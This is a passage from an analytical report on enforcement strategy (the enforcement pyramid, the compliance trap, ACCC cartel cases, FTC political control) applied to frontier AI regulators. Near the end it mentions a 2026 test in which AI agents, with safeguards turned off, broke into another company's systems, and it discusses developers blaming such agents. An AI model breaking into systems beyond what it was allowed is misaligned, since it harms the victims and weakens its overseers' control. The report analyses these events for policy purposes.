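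They also described a second pyramid, for a whole industry, which starts with self-regulation. At the next level, companies write their own rules and the state approves and enforces them. Above that, the state writes the rules and decides case by case whether to punish breaches. At the top, it must punish every breach. The prospect of moving up gives an industry association a reason to discipline its own members.

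Ayres and Braithwaite's book offers suggestive evidence at best that a severe top sanction is valuable. A study of 96 Australian agencies found a group that hardly ever used their enormous powers, such as closing down a broadcaster or stopping production on an oil rig. Ayres and Braithwaite called these agencies "benign big guns", but admitted that the study could not measure whether they achieved their goals, so some may simply have been timid.

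A regulator with weak sanctions can secure compliance for a while by appearing more powerful than it is. The British water pollution inspectors studied by the sociologist Keith Hawkins could threaten only trivial fines, so they talked up the humiliation of a court appearance and made prosecution sound inevitable. Ayres and Braithwaite doubted that such a bluff would last in a more litigious culture such as America's, and it would probably not last long against a frontier developer's lawyers. Ayres and Braithwaite also suggested that an agency with strong legal powers but weak political support could gain a great deal from a single famous victory, in a case where it did have that support. Losing such a case would expose the agency's weakness.

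A regulator that has regular, friendly dealings with the companies it supervises risks coming to serve their interests. Ayres and Braithwaite proposed giving citizens' groups a formal role in enforcement, so that someone outside the relationship could object.

### Other ways to enforce

Legislators can require the same strict penalty for every breach. Ayres and Braithwaite compared this to an army burning the bridges behind it, because a regulator without discretion cannot back down. Removing discretion also makes it harder for politicians to ask for leniency towards a favoured company or severity towards a disliked one. Uniform penalties work best where the regulator and the company meet only once and have no future relationship to protect, and where anyone can see whether the company has broken the rule.

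A fixed penalty would suit a missed deadline for reporting an incident much better than a failure to reduce risk adequately. Few duties of frontier developers are as clear as a reporting deadline. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommended that regulators begin mostly with broad principles, because the risks were poorly understood and safety practices were new, and move towards specific rules later. The paper acknowledged that principles cost more to enforce.

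Under risk-based enforcement, the regulator sends its staff where a failure is most likely or would do most harm. This suits an agency with thousands of companies and few inspectors. With only a handful of frontier developers, the regulator mainly has to choose which activities to examine, such as internal tests with the safeguards turned off, rather than which companies. The approach depends on the regulator's ability to judge risks in advance, and it doesn't settle how forcefully to respond once an inspector finds a problem. Black and Baldwin (2010), in *Really responsive risk-based regulation*, argued that risk-based regulators still have to respond to a company's behaviour, attitude and culture, and to check how well their own regime performs.

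A regulator can also put most of its effort into a few exemplary cases and rely on them to deter other companies, an effect that Shimshack and Ward found among paper mills. Ayres and Braithwaite thought it better to publicise a single escalation to a very severe sanction, after ample warning, than to impose repeated vindictive penalties. Concentrating on a few cases makes most sense for a new regulator that has strong evidence and oversees an industry small enough for every company to follow them. But other companies may draw no lesson from a case if they think the regulator chose its target for political reasons.

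In *Really responsive regulation* (2008), Baldwin and Black proposed the most demanding alternative to the pyramid, which they thought pays too much attention to the company's attitude. They wanted regulators to also consider how the company works and understands its situation, the institutions around the regulator, how different regulatory tools operate, and how all of these change. In their scheme, a regulator detects breaches, develops a response, applies it, measures whether it worked and modifies it. A regulator that keeps fining companies for late paperwork while serious incidents go unreported would notice the problem at the measurement step.

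Baldwin and Black applied this approach to British environmental and fisheries controls. They conceded that it is hard to do, but thought the alternative could be an expensive way of "shooting in the dark". The approach suits a well-staffed regulator in a field that changes quickly. Its drawback, which tit-for-tat avoids, is that the regulator's response depends on so many things that a company may be unable to predict it, and the threat then gives the company little guidance on what to do next. A new AI regulator might do better to revise its methods once a year and keep its response to an individual breach simple.

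### What happened when researchers tested the theory

Ayres and Braithwaite drew on years of fieldwork, but for a long time hardly anyone tested their theory as a whole. Vibeke Nielsen and Christine Parker did so by asking businesses how a regulator had treated them. Their research project concerned the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission, according to Melbourne Law School's *Related Projects*. *Testing responsive regulation in regulatory enforcement* (Nielsen and Parker, 2009) measures how firms perceived the regulator's reactions and counter-reactions during an investigation. It distinguishes a tit-for-tat version of the theory, in which the regulator becomes tougher or milder as the company does, from a version that draws on restorative justice, which tries to get offenders to acknowledge and repair harm.

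They found little evidence that regulators used tit-for-tat enforcement. Where regulators did use it, a small amount of evidence suggested that it changed companies' behaviour but not their attitudes. There was clearer evidence that restorative enforcement improved attitudes but not behaviour.

This fits poorly with Ayres and Braithwaite's expectation that one strategy would improve both. It does not refute them, because regulators seldom use the strategy and researchers can therefore learn little about its effects. Another limitation is that Nielsen and Parker measured companies' perceptions. A company under investigation may experience a carefully graduated response as one long attack, or fail to notice that the regulator has softened. Such misperceptions are a problem for the research, but they are also a failure of the strategy, because tit-for-tat works only if the company recognises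 it.

The enforcement pyramid has been popular even though regulators have found gradual escalation difficult in practice. Mascini (2013), in *Why was the enforcement pyramid so influential?*, suggested that officials like it because it gives a theoretical justification for the professional freedom they already want. He thought it appealed to scholars because it offered a practical way to improve regulation when many people preferred to take the politics out of it. As a result, he argued, researchers reduced responsive regulation to the pyramid and neglected the moral and political questions about regulating capitalism that Ayres and Braithwaite had cared about.

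He mostly objects to how others used the theory. His objection still matters for AI, because regulators cannot use a diagram of sanctions to decide whether a developer that risked other people's safety did something wrong, or who has the authority to say so. Parker's compliance trap depends on the same judgement.

In *Consequences of Tit-for-Tat Enforcement*, Gezelius (2019) argued that tit-for-tat is most likely to work where the law matches people's moral views, meaning that they support what it requires, accept the legislator's authority, and agree with it about who is to blame. He built this hypothesis from earlier theories and field studies and did not test it. For frontier AI, agreement about blame looks like the least secure of the three conditions. Engineers may feel that nobody is guilty when an AI agent does something no one told it to do, and may then see even a mild sanction as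 unjust.

### When one failure could be irreversible

Under tit-for-tat, the company can always commit one breach before the regulator punishes it. In the game, the regulator loses a few points, which it can recover over later rounds. But if a developer releases a model that helps someone kill thousands of people, nothing the regulator does afterwards can make up for it.

At a weight of 0.8, lasting cooperation is worth 15 points to the regulator and lasting conflict is worth 5, so a gentle start can gain it 10 points. If the first breach would lose the regulator 1,000 points, and strict enforcement would prevent that breach, a gentle start is a mistake when the chance of a breach is more than about 1 percent. The 1,000 is arbitrary, but whenever the possible loss is very large, a regulator would need great confidence in a company before relying on persuasion alone.

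Defenders of the pyramid can reply that a regulator need not start at the bottom. The UK Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, has a policy of using stronger powers as problems become more frequent or severe. The same policy allows it to use its most significant powers immediately in serious or high-risk cases (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026, *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*). Italy's data protection authority temporarily banned ChatGPT in March 2023 over its use of personal data. Ayres and Braithwaite also accepted that regulators need sanctions that physically prevent harm, such as taking away a licence, because some companies do not respond to incentives.

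The reply is sound but demands a lot of the regulator, which has to recognise the danger before the harm occurs, when the evidence is weakest. It also needs political backing from the start, because it cannot point to a series of ignored warnings when the company accuses it of overreacting. Temporary measures make early action easier. If a two-week suspension turns out to be unnecessary, it costs the developer some revenue and the regulator can lift it. Legislators could also require approval before a dangerous test or release, so that the regulator would not have to wait for a breach.

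### How guidance softens a strict duty

A duty that looks absolute may be less strict than its wording suggests. Reed and colleagues examined European and British rules that make an organisation responsible for a result, whatever the reason for failure. Under EU data protection law, an organisation that decides how to use personal data must comply with the law's principles and be able to prove it. Authorities have refused to accept an AI system's independence as an excuse. When the Dutch tax authority's scoring system wrongly marked thousands of benefit applicants from certain minorities as suspected fraudsters, the tax authority argued that no human had decided to discriminate. The Dutch data protection authority rejected this argument.

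The duty weakens when the regulator explains how to meet it. Regulators publish guidance, and their enforcement policies often say or imply that a company that followed it will only have to correct the problem for the future. The guidance mostly asks companies to set up systems for managing risk. Since no such system can prevent every failure, a regulator finds it hard to justify a heavy penalty for an isolated one. Reed and colleagues conclude that the real standard becomes something like "due diligence", which is stricter than reasonable care but well short of an absolute obligation. Their conclusion rests on legal analysis rather than a count of cases, and Microsoft helped fund the research.

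Guidance changes what counts as cheating in the game between regulator and firm. A developer that followed the recommended procedures may have complied even if its agents broke into another company's systems. A tit-for-tat regulator would then have no violation to punish and would stay with persuasion, at the bottom of the pyramid, however serious the damage.

This tells the developer what to do and keeps the regulator from punishing people for accidents they could not have foreseen. But it also makes it important what the developer knew, and Reed and colleagues point out that close monitoring produces the evidence a regulator needs to hold a company liable. A company that monitors its agents only lightly can more plausibly claim ignorance. A regulator could remove some of that advantage by treating inadequate records as a separate breach, with a penalty at least as large as the one the missing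 evidence might have supported.

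## Why do regulators avoid the sanctions most likely to work?

The enforcement pyramid works only if companies believe that the regulator will escalate. The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) explicitly followed the pyramid in the late 1990s, and companies settled most of its cartel cases or lost them in court. Yet the government left a senior ACCC post vacant for three years, gave the ACCC's chairman a shorter final term than usual, and in 2003 replaced him with someone business leaders preferred. *The "Compliance" Trap* (Parker, 2006) uses this history to explain why most regulators settle for weaker sanctions.

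### Parker's study of Australian cartels

A cartel is a group of companies that should be competing but secretly agree on prices or divide customers between them. Such agreements were normal in Australia until the Trade Practices Act of 1974, and in 1965 hundreds of trade associations had them. The ACCC enforces the Act, but it has to ask a court to impose penalties.

Parker drew on 83 interviews: 37 with ACCC staff, 21 with specialist lawyers and other advisers, and 25 with people in the businesses or industries affected by enforcement. John Braithwaite, who helped devise the pyramid, conducted seven of them. Parker conducted the rest, taking notes instead of recording them, hoping people would speak more freely. She concentrated on four cartels, in freight, concrete, electrical transformers and fire protection, which her interviewees generally counted among the ACCC's greatest successes.

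The penalties in these cases were too small to deter. The maximum for a company had been A$10 million per offence since 1993, but courts never came close to imposing it. The transformer cartel's estimated profits were more than twice its penalties, and the fire protection cartel's were more than 50 times its penalties. Parker cites an estimate that authorities catch as few as one cartel in six or seven. If they catch one in six, the transformer companies paid less than a twelfth of what Becker's condition requires.

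Higher fines would not have solved the problem everywhere. Many of the fire protection companies were too small to pay the maximum, an example of Coffee's deterrence trap. In industries with a large turnover, even the maximum would have been too low to deter companies.

The ACCC therefore made the investigation itself expensive. TNT, one of the freight companies, settled in an afternoon, after its chief executive met the ACCC's chairman and two of his colleagues without lawyers. The ACCC first suggested A$23 million but accepted A$6 million. Someone who knew the company's side of the case told Parker that the *Australian Financial Review* had been running at least one story a week about it, which hurt TNT's standing with investors. The distraction to its managers had cost TNT far more than its legal fees.

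The ACCC also pursued everyone who had contributed to a cartel, including individuals, for whom a small penalty or a public finding of guilt could matter more than for a large company. It made companies set up independently audited compliance programmes. It usually refused to settle unless the company admitted the breach and a court declared the conduct unlawful. Afterwards it told the press what harm the cartel had done, while campaigning for prison sentences for such offences.

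Companies settled and then complained. TNT said it had dropped its defence "purely for commercial reasons" and accepted no guilt. The chairman of Caltex, an oil company, called the way the ACCC's chairman did his job "unfair, unjust and immoral". Lawyers objected that the ACCC had acted on a whistleblower's word and entered several oil companies' offices unannounced, treating their managers like criminals who might destroy evidence.

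The transformer case shows how differently the ACCC and an offender could see the same offence. The ACCC's chairman told newspapers afterwards that the cartel had illegally gained tens of millions of dollars by pushing up prices, although the ACCC had given the court no evidence of higher prices. Robert Wilson, who ran one of the companies and had cooperated from the first day, told Parker that he knew he was breaking the law but wanted to keep his factory going after its workforce fell from 350 to 190. Fines were then about A$100,000, and he thought that well worth risking. Parker warns that offenders may tell such stories to avoid blaming themselves, but Wilson admitted the offence and still felt that the ACCC had misrepresented his motives.

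Business leaders often accused the ACCC of holding trials in the media, which was probably an exaggeration. Parker cites research by the legal scholar Karen Yeung, who found that only 12 percent of the ACCC's press releases concerned cases still in progress, and that 88 percent of those gave no ACCC opinion on the case. These figures cover only press releases, though, and the chairman also gave many interviews.

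### How the trap works

Parker's argument has five steps:

1. A company can treat an affordable fine as a cost of doing business. The fine does not deter it, and gives its managers no reason to think the conduct was wrong.
2. A regulator that wants to change behaviour therefore adds moral condemnation. It uses publicity, demands admissions and makes the company reform itself.
3. Condemnation persuades people only if they accept that the offence is serious. If political leaders treat it as a technical matter, managers feel that the regulator has branded honest people as criminals.
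4. Some of these managers become less willing to cooperate or to obey the law for its own sake. The largest companies also ask ministers to restrain the regulator or replace its leaders.
5. Most regulators avoid this conflict. They accept the companies' view of the law most of the time and take only the most flagrant cases to court.

In what Parker calls the compliance trap, a regulator without political support can either choose to be weak or act firmly and have politicians weaken it. Better technique cannot solve this, because the two sides disagree about whether the conduct was wrong. The regulator could leave every dispute to the courts, but then it would be relying on fines again.

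She suggests two ways to make the trap less likely. Regulators should refuse settlements in which a company makes admissions only for the purposes of the case, and should challenge any company that later denies what it admitted. Legislators should give regulators a full range of sanctions, including criminal ones. She values criminal penalties more for showing that society regards the offence as a serious wrong than for the fear they cause.

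Her most hopeful example comes from consumer protection. An insurer's agents had mis-sold policies to Aboriginal people in remote northern Australia. Senior executives travelled there to meet the victims, apologised at a press conference, paid generous compensation and funded consumer education. After that, nobody could plausibly deny that the company had done wrong. But the executives could meet these victims, whereas a price-fixing cartel may take a few cents from each of a million people.

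Parker thought that studying successful cases was a cautious test, because a regulator that ran into trouble after its best cases would presumably do worse after its failures. But the most vigorous cases are also the most likely to provoke a backlash, so her selection may have exaggerated the backlash. She also had no comparison with an equally forceful regulator that had firm political support. Her study makes the trap plausible but cannot establish how common it is.

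### Did tough enforcement weaken companies' commitment?

Parker later tested the fourth step with the political scientist Vibeke Nielsen, using a survey of large Australian businesses from 2004 and 2005 (Parker and Nielsen, 2011, *The Fels Effect*). They had sent questionnaires to 2,321 companies and received 999 usable replies. They asked what companies thought of the ACCC, whether they felt a duty to obey the law, and what they did to comply.

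About 46 percent of companies saw the ACCC as threatening and not very fair, 35 percent as fair but not much of a threat, and 19 percent as both strong and fair. Companies in the last group did as much to comply as those that merely felt threatened, and had better attitudes to the law. Those that saw the ACCC as fair but weak did less to comply and had no better attitudes.

Companies that thought severe enforcement likely also reported a stronger sense of duty to obey the law, the opposite of what the ACCC's critics had predicted. This commitment was weaker among companies with a low opinion of the ACCC's strategy, such as those that thought it chased publicity or pursued unimportant cases. This second finding fits Parker's argument better. Companies that had dealt with the ACCC in the previous six years did more to comply, but were also readier to fight it and look for ways around the law.

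These are correlations from a single survey, and a company that already takes the law seriously may pay more attention to the regulator. Opinions of the ACCC also explained little of the variation in attitudes. Still, the results suggest a regulator can be severe without losing most companies' goodwill.

This weakens only one part of the fourth step. The chief executives who attacked the ACCC in the newspapers did not speak for all large companies, but a few of these executives could still reach the prime minister. In an industry with only a few frontier developers, a regulator could have the sympathy of most businesses in the country and still face determined lobbying from every company it supervises.

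### The campaign against Allan Fels

Allan Fels, who led the ACCC and its predecessor from 1991 to 2003, sought publicity partly to frighten potential offenders and partly to protect the ACCC. In a 2003 lecture, *The Future of Competition Law*, he said the politics surrounding the ACCC's powers, budget and appointments were under pressure from many interest groups, above all big business. He believed that public support made it harder for companies to get the law softened in private.

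In June 2001 Fels called for prison sentences for members of serious cartels. The University of Melbourne's *Archive List* records his reasons, including that prison "will focus the mind of an executive" in a way that fines do not. Four months later, according to the Australian Treasury's *Trade Practices Act Review*, the prime minister announced an independent review of the competition rules and how the ACCC administered them. Complaints from large and small businesses had prompted the review. Sir Daryl Dawson, a former judge of Australia's highest court, chaired it.

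In its *Submissions to the Dawson Review of the Trade Practices Act 1974* (2003), the Business Council of Australia, which represents large companies, asked for measures to make the ACCC more accountable and "restore business confidence". By then the government had declined to reappoint Allan Asher, Fels's deputy, and had reappointed Fels for three years and eight months instead of the customary five years. Parker relies here on a biography of Fels, whose author took the shorter term as a warning to Fels to behave. She and Nielsen later described that biography as highly sympathetic. Parker also presumes that Asher left because his vigorous methods had made him unpopular.

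The review recommended a code for the ACCC's dealings with the media, as the companies wanted, but also much higher civil penalties and criminal sanctions for serious cartels. The government accepted the criminal sanctions in principle. In *Business Welcomes Dawson Report* (2003), the Business Council of Australia also accepted them in principle but stressed the practical difficulties.

This complicates Parker's account. The campaign against Fels may have kept him from serving a full final term, but the government that shortened his term also moved towards harsher laws. Companies had more to gain from a milder chairman than from arguing that cartels weren't wrong, which had become hard to do in public.

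Graeme Samuel, who succeeded Fels in 2003, promised "no trial by media". Parker suspected that the ACCC would now enforce the law formally and cautiously, even if Parliament made cartels a crime. The government published its proposals in 2005, and then the debate stalled.

An enforcement case revived the proposal to make cartel conduct a crime. In November 2007 a court imposed record penalties on Visy, one of Australia's largest manufacturers, whose billionaire chairman, Richard Pratt, apologised publicly. Two months later, the newly elected Labor government published a draft bill. Parliament passed the law in 2009 with the support of both main parties, making cartel conduct punishable by up to ten years in prison. Parker, Haines and colleagues (2011), in *Report on Interviews with Civil Respondents in Cartel Cases*, describe the change as a reform from above, which the ACCC, Australia's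 competition regulator, had championed for years.

The ACCC had gained political backing, partly because it had won a famous case without it. Ayres and Braithwaite had predicted that such a victory could strengthen a regulator. The Visy case also counts against a simple version of the trap, in which a regulator stops pursuing powerful companies after losing its boldest leader.

### What changed after 2009

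Penalties had been rising before the criminal law took effect. The median penalty for a company rose from about A$522,000 in 1993–1999 to about A$827,000 in 2000–2009. The second period covers both Fels's last years and most of Samuel's time in office, so these figures cannot show which of them was tougher.

Prosecutors first brought criminal charges against individuals under the new law in early 2018, more than eight years after it took effect. By August 2020 they had five prosecutions under way but had not sent an executive to prison, according to MLex (2020), a news service that covers regulation. A court sentenced the first individuals in June 2022, in a case against a money transfer business, the law firm Maddocks reported. Its *Cartel and anti-competitive conduct* notes that the prison terms the ACCC counted among its successes that year were all suspended.

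Legislators meanwhile kept raising maximum penalties. The fixed amount used to set a company's maximum has since risen from A$50 million to A$100 million, according to the law firm Johnson Winter Slattery. Yet Maddocks (2026) called 2025 "another relatively quiet year" for enforcement against cartels and similar conduct.

Some delay was unavoidable because the new offences applied only to conduct after July 2009, cartels operate in secret, and criminal cases require stronger proof than civil ones. Parliament had also made the use of this more frightening sanction depend on another authority. The ACCC cannot bring serious criminal charges itself and has to refer the case to the national public prosecutor, who decides whether to proceed.

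Criminal penalties did not settle the moral argument either. Parker and colleagues interviewed 19 business people and six company lawyers who had been through cartel cases between 2004 and 2010. Senior people in large companies mostly accepted that serious cartels should be a crime, but blamed breaches on rogue employees. People from small businesses often thought they had done only what they needed to survive. Most successful cases were against small businesses, so the ACCC was mainly punishing the people least convinced they had done wrong.

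The interviewees remembered the investigation as harder than the penalty, much as TNT had. Parker and Caron Beaton-Wells, who led the wider project, later called the empirical case for criminal sanctions against cartels "thin". Their research raised doubts about how much prison deters and whether cartel conduct is inherently criminal. If they are right, a new criminal offence may show that political leaders take a breach seriously without persuading the people who commit it that it is serious.

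### Other reasons for soft enforcement

A regulator may avoid its strongest sanctions because it lacks money and staff, even if no minister has ever interfered. Langevoort, in The Regulatory Review, treats finding adequate resources and winning agreement among competing sources of power as separate challenges. In Australia, money was probably not the main constraint. Fels thought that the ACCC's capacity had roughly matched its task in recent years, and one lawyer complained to Parker that the agency never weighed the cost of a case and "just keeps going". A lack of resources could constrain a new AI regulator with unfilled posts much more.

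A regulator may instead be captured, meaning that it has come to serve the industry it supervises, often because its officials see the world as the companies do. Parker thinks most regulators end up close to capture, so trapped and captured regulators can look the same from outside. But trapped officials would like to punish a company and expect to lose the political fight, while captured officials see no reason to punish it.

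Officials may also be unsure whether they would win in court. Before 1993, the ACCC had a poor record of winning or settling cartel cases. After record penalties against the freight and concrete companies, most other companies settled. Legal uncertainty may also explain much of the wait for criminal convictions, since neither prosecutors nor judges had experience with the new offences.

Finally, the regulator may believe that cooperation works better. Scholz's example of the California manufacturer shows that it sometimes does. But a regulator that cooperates still has to check the results. *What Are the Perils of Voluntary Compliance?* warns that where the state does little monitoring or enforcement, some people keep obeying the law while others stop, and the law and social norms may diverge.

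| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Thin resources | Sanctions become harsher when the budget grows, although ministers are no more supportive | The regulator drops cheap cases as readily as expensive ones |
| Capture | Officials share the companies' view and never propose a harsh sanction | Officials propose harsh sanctions and their superiors overrule them |
| Legal uncertainty | Enforcement becomes firmer once a court has clarified the rule | The regulator is lenient even where the law is clear |
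| Belief in cooperation | Companies fix their breaches, and those that refuse face harsher sanctions | Leniency continues for companies that break the same rule repeatedly |
| Compliance trap | Officials drop a sanction after a company complains to ministers, and act more firmly when new ministers back them | Enforcement stays soft under leaders who clearly support it |

Much of this evidence is in internal files, such as draft decisions, legal advice and records of meetings with ministers. Public statistics are of little help. *Building Better Compliance* points out that nobody routinely collects data on corporate compliance in the United States the way the government surveys crime victims.

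The best test would be a change of political leadership while the law and the regulator's budget stayed the same. Australia does not provide one, because the government, the penalties and the prosecutor's role all changed within about two years. Its history gives good evidence that large companies lobby against a forceful regulator and some evidence that governments respond, but much weaker evidence that the regulator then becomes more lenient. Several explanations can also be true at once. An agency with few staff has more reason to fear a political fight, and an unclear law gives a company a respectable argument to take to a minister.

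### Are breaches of AI safety duties wrongs or paperwork?

If Parker is right, a regulator will probably have the most trouble when it condemns something that people regard as a formality. Some of a frontier developer's duties may look like formalities. If a company submits a safety document three weeks late or leaves out a section, nobody has suffered, and its engineers may see only a clerical lapse. A regulator that called them reckless would face the complaint that Australian lawyers made about the ACCC, that it used a sledgehammer to crack a nut. A modest fixed penalty avoids this problem because the company can pay it without agreeing that it did anything immoral.

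A developer may also leave out a document to hide something serious, such as a test it never ran or alarming results. Concealment is much easier to condemn than lateness, and at the American paper mills deliberate misreporting could lead to jail. An AI regulator therefore has to find out why a document is missing before deciding how strongly to react.

A dangerous test looks more like a wrong, especially if it has a victim. Parker observed that most businesses think anticompetitive conduct is bad when it is done to them. Australian companies also agreed more strongly with the consumer protection aims of their law than with its competition aims. A frontier developer would presumably be outraged if a rival's agents broke into its systems, and a regulator can appeal to that reaction when the developer's agents have done the same to someone else.

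OpenAI still has a good reply, because its July 2026 test measured how well its models could hack, which a careful company ought to know. Engineers who believe they were doing safety work will resent an accusation of recklessness, much as Wilson resented the suggestion that he had been greedy. The regulator's criticism would be easier to defend if it addressed a particular decision, such as turning off safeguards in a sandbox that could not contain the agents, rather than the purpose of the test.

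The regulator should also expect a version of the rogue employee defence. Senior people in large Australian companies blamed cartels on individuals who had acted without permission. A developer can blame an AI agent in the same way, and unlike an employee, the agent has no lawyer and cannot contradict the company's account. To answer this defence, the regulator needs to know who approved the conditions of the test and what they had been told about the risks.

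If there is a victim, the regulator could follow the Australian insurance case and, before agreeing to a settlement, ask the managers who approved the test to meet the people whose systems or data the agents had entered. It can't do this when an equally dangerous test happened to harm nobody. The company can then call the test a successful experiment, and the regulator has to persuade people that it was wrong by describing a disaster that could have happened.

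## How do politicians strengthen or restrain an enforcer?

Politicians have five main ways to strengthen or restrain an enforcement agency. They can choose its leaders, set its budget, rewrite its statute, tell it to review or drop cases, and praise or attack it in public. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American agency that polices unfair competition and the deception of consumers, has met with both strong political support and fierce anger. In 1975 Congress gave it broad powers to write rules for whole industries, but in 1980 Congress let its money run out and it closed for a day.

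### The budget and the statute

In 1977 President Jimmy Carter made Michael Pertschuk, a former senior aide to the Senate Commerce Committee, chairman of the FTC. The next year the agency proposed banning all television advertising aimed at children too young to understand that an advertisement is trying to sell them something. For older children, it proposed banning advertisements for the sugary foods most harmful to teeth and making advertisers of other sugary foods pay for health messages.

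Broadcasters, advertisers, food companies and toy makers fought the plan in court and in Congress. A federal judge barred Pertschuk from the proceeding because his public statements suggested he had already made up his mind, but an appeals court reversed that ruling at the end of 1979. The Washington Post attacked the proposal in an editorial titled "The FTC as National Nanny".

Congress restrained the FTC through both its budget and legislation. On 1 May 1980 the agency's funding lapsed and it sent its staff home. Later that month Congress passed a law that barred the FTC from using unfairness as a ground for restricting children's advertising. The law also limited the agency's work on insurance and funeral homes, and allowed the two chambers of Congress to veto its future rules, a power that the Supreme Court struck down in 1983. The FTC abandoned its proceeding on children's advertising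 in 1981.

A budget cut is hard to limit to particular cases. The closure in 1980 interrupted all the FTC's cases, including those its critics supported. A change to the statute can target one proceeding and lasts until another Congress reverses it, but it needs a majority in both chambers and usually the president's signature. Threatening a cut is often more useful to a politician than making one, because the threat can win concessions on the statute.

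The FTC's workforce fell from more than 1,700 in 1979 to under 1,000 a decade later. Retaliation by Congress does not explain all of the decline, because Ronald Reagan's first chairman of the agency, James Miller, wanted a smaller FTC and asked Congress for less money.

### Was the FTC ever out of control?

Weingast and Moran (1983) argued in *Bureaucratic Discretion or Congressional Control?* that the FTC had been following Congress all along, contrary to the usual account of these events, in which the agency was out of control until Congress intervened. During the 1970s, the senators on the subcommittee that oversaw the agency wanted it to be aggressive. By 1979 most of them had left, and their successors disliked the cases that the earlier members had encouraged, though on this account the agency itself had changed little.

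To test the idea, Weingast and Moran compared the kinds of cases the FTC opened between 1964 and 1976 with the voting records of senators on the subcommittee that oversaw it. They measured those records with scores from Americans for Democratic Action, a liberal pressure group that rates members of Congress by their votes. The mix of cases changed with the subcommittee's scores and with the agency's budget.

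They also explained why visible punishment is a poor measure of political control. An agency that knows what its overseers want will usually do it without a hearing or a budget cut. Overseers may therefore have the closest control in years when they use neither, just as an absence of fines may mean that companies are obeying the rules.

Critics doubted that the statistics could show so much congressional control. Timothy Muris, who later became the FTC's chairman, disputed its extent in a 1986 comment. The political scientist Terry Moe argued in *An Assessment of the Positive Theory of "Congressional Dominance"* (1987) that the theory neglected presidents, courts and the agency's own leaders. The FTC's history supports his point about presidents, since the agency's revival began in 1970 under chairmen appointed by Richard Nixon, a Republican. The consumer movement may also have influenced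 senators and FTC officials at the same time, in which case their positions would have shifted together even if neither group controlled the other.

The study is good evidence that the agency and its overseers changed course together, but weaker evidence that the subcommittee controlled the agency. Since 2025, the president's influence has been much easier to see than Congress's.

### Choosing and removing leaders

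Congress gave the FTC five commissioners with seven-year terms and let the president remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The Supreme Court upheld this protection in Humphrey's Executor (1935). In March 2025 President Donald Trump nevertheless fired both Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. According to National Law Review's *Supreme Court Slaughters Humprey's Executor* (2026), the administration accused neither of misconduct and wrote only that their continued service was "inconsistent with the Administration's priorities".

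On 29 June 2026, in Trump v. Slaughter, the Supreme Court ruled six to three that the president had acted lawfully and that the restriction on removal was unconstitutional. It overruled the 1935 decision except for agencies that exercise no executive power, which include hardly any enforcers.

The president could already choose the FTC's chairman and fill its vacancies, and now he can also dismiss any commissioner over a single case. He may never need to, because a commissioner who wants to sanction a company the president favours will expect to be dismissed and may hold back. For the same reason, a commissioner who is reluctant to pursue a company the president dislikes may do so anyway.

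By late 2026 the FTC had two commissioners, both Republicans. The law limits each party to three of the five seats but has not ensured that the other party holds any. Boursorama's *La FTC s'intéresse à l'IA de Google dans les établissements scolaires*, a translated Reuters report, describes the Senate hearing of Trump's nominee for a third seat, Chris Mufarrige, who already ran the agency's consumer protection work. Trump had withdrawn another nominee, the head of a car accessories company, the month before.

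New leaders can change what an agency investigates as well as how severe it is. In January 2024, under its Democratic chair, Lina Khan, the FTC ordered Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI to explain their partnerships with one another. Khan wanted to know whether the deals gave dominant firms undue influence (O'Brien, 2024, *FTC opens investigation into Big Tech's partnerships with leading AI startups*). Under her Republican successor, Andrew Ferguson, the agency has asked Anthropic and OpenAI about harm to consumers.

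Ferguson's FTC has been tougher than Khan's on some subjects. On 28 October 2026 it ordered nine companies to explain how they use personal data to set prices and pay. When it announced the orders, it complained that the previous administration's study had examined only consultancies and "learned nothing about actual pricing decisions". Both commissioners voted for the orders, according to National Law Review's *FTC Launches Personalized Pricing and Compensation 6(b) Study* (2026).

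### Reviewing and dropping cases

In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told the FTC to review every investigation begun under the previous administration for legal theories that "unduly burden AI innovation". It also told the agency to review its final orders and seek to change or cancel any with the same effect.

One such order concerned Rytr, a small company that sold an AI writing assistant whose features included writing customer reviews. A user could enter a few words and receive a long review with details the user had never supplied. In 2024 the FTC alleged that this gave subscribers the means to deceive shoppers, and Rytr agreed to an order that barred it from offering the feature. In December 2025 the FTC reopened and cancelled the order, saying that the original complaint had not established a violation and that the order burdened innovation.

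The White House may not have changed the outcome. Ferguson had voted against the Rytr case in 2024, as a commissioner in the minority, so he would probably have wanted to cancel the order anyway. Even so, other companies can infer from the reversal that an order may last only as long as the administration that obtained it. A company facing a demanding settlement then has a reason to delay until the next election.

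### Public support and public attack

A public statement takes a politician little effort, and it can show officials which cases will bring them support. On 30 November 2026, 37 House Democrats asked the FTC and the Justice Department to investigate Google's plan to cut schools off from its search engine if they disable AI for students. Hendrix and Jackson (2026), in *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*, list the letter among dozens of similar announcements. When a Democratic senator raised Google's policy at Mufarrige's hearing, Mufarrige said the agency took the matter very seriously. Nominees have reason to please senators, so his answer is weak evidence that a case will follow.

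In his own statements, however, President Trump has resisted calls to slow AI development. In October he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate the government's work on AI. The FTC has since adopted his term in legal documents, calling artificial intelligence "Super Intelligence" in its October pricing orders.

### The investigation of the AI laboratories

An FTC official confirmed on 30 September 2026 that the agency was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, the research group that had analysed the July break-in at Hugging Face. According to *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026), the inquiry began before the break-in, so the break-in cannot have prompted it.

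On 14 October the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands, each more than 50 pages long, for documents on safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy. On 26 October it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. By 4 November it had not announced formal action against either company or a date for the testimony, according to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026).

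Ferguson said in September that reviews of the logs showed the AI systems following instructions rather than acting on their own. If he is right, a developer will find it harder to blame its agents. He also co-chairs a White House task force that has ordered AI companies to report safety incidents immediately. He therefore helps run the president's AI policy while leading the agency that may sanction the companies.

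Anthropic filed to go public on the day the FTC demanded its executives' testimony, and warned investors that it would probably remain under disproportionate government scrutiny. In *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, Curi (2026) thought the administration's focus on the company appeared to confirm the warning. Anthropic had already clashed with the government over the June order against its models.

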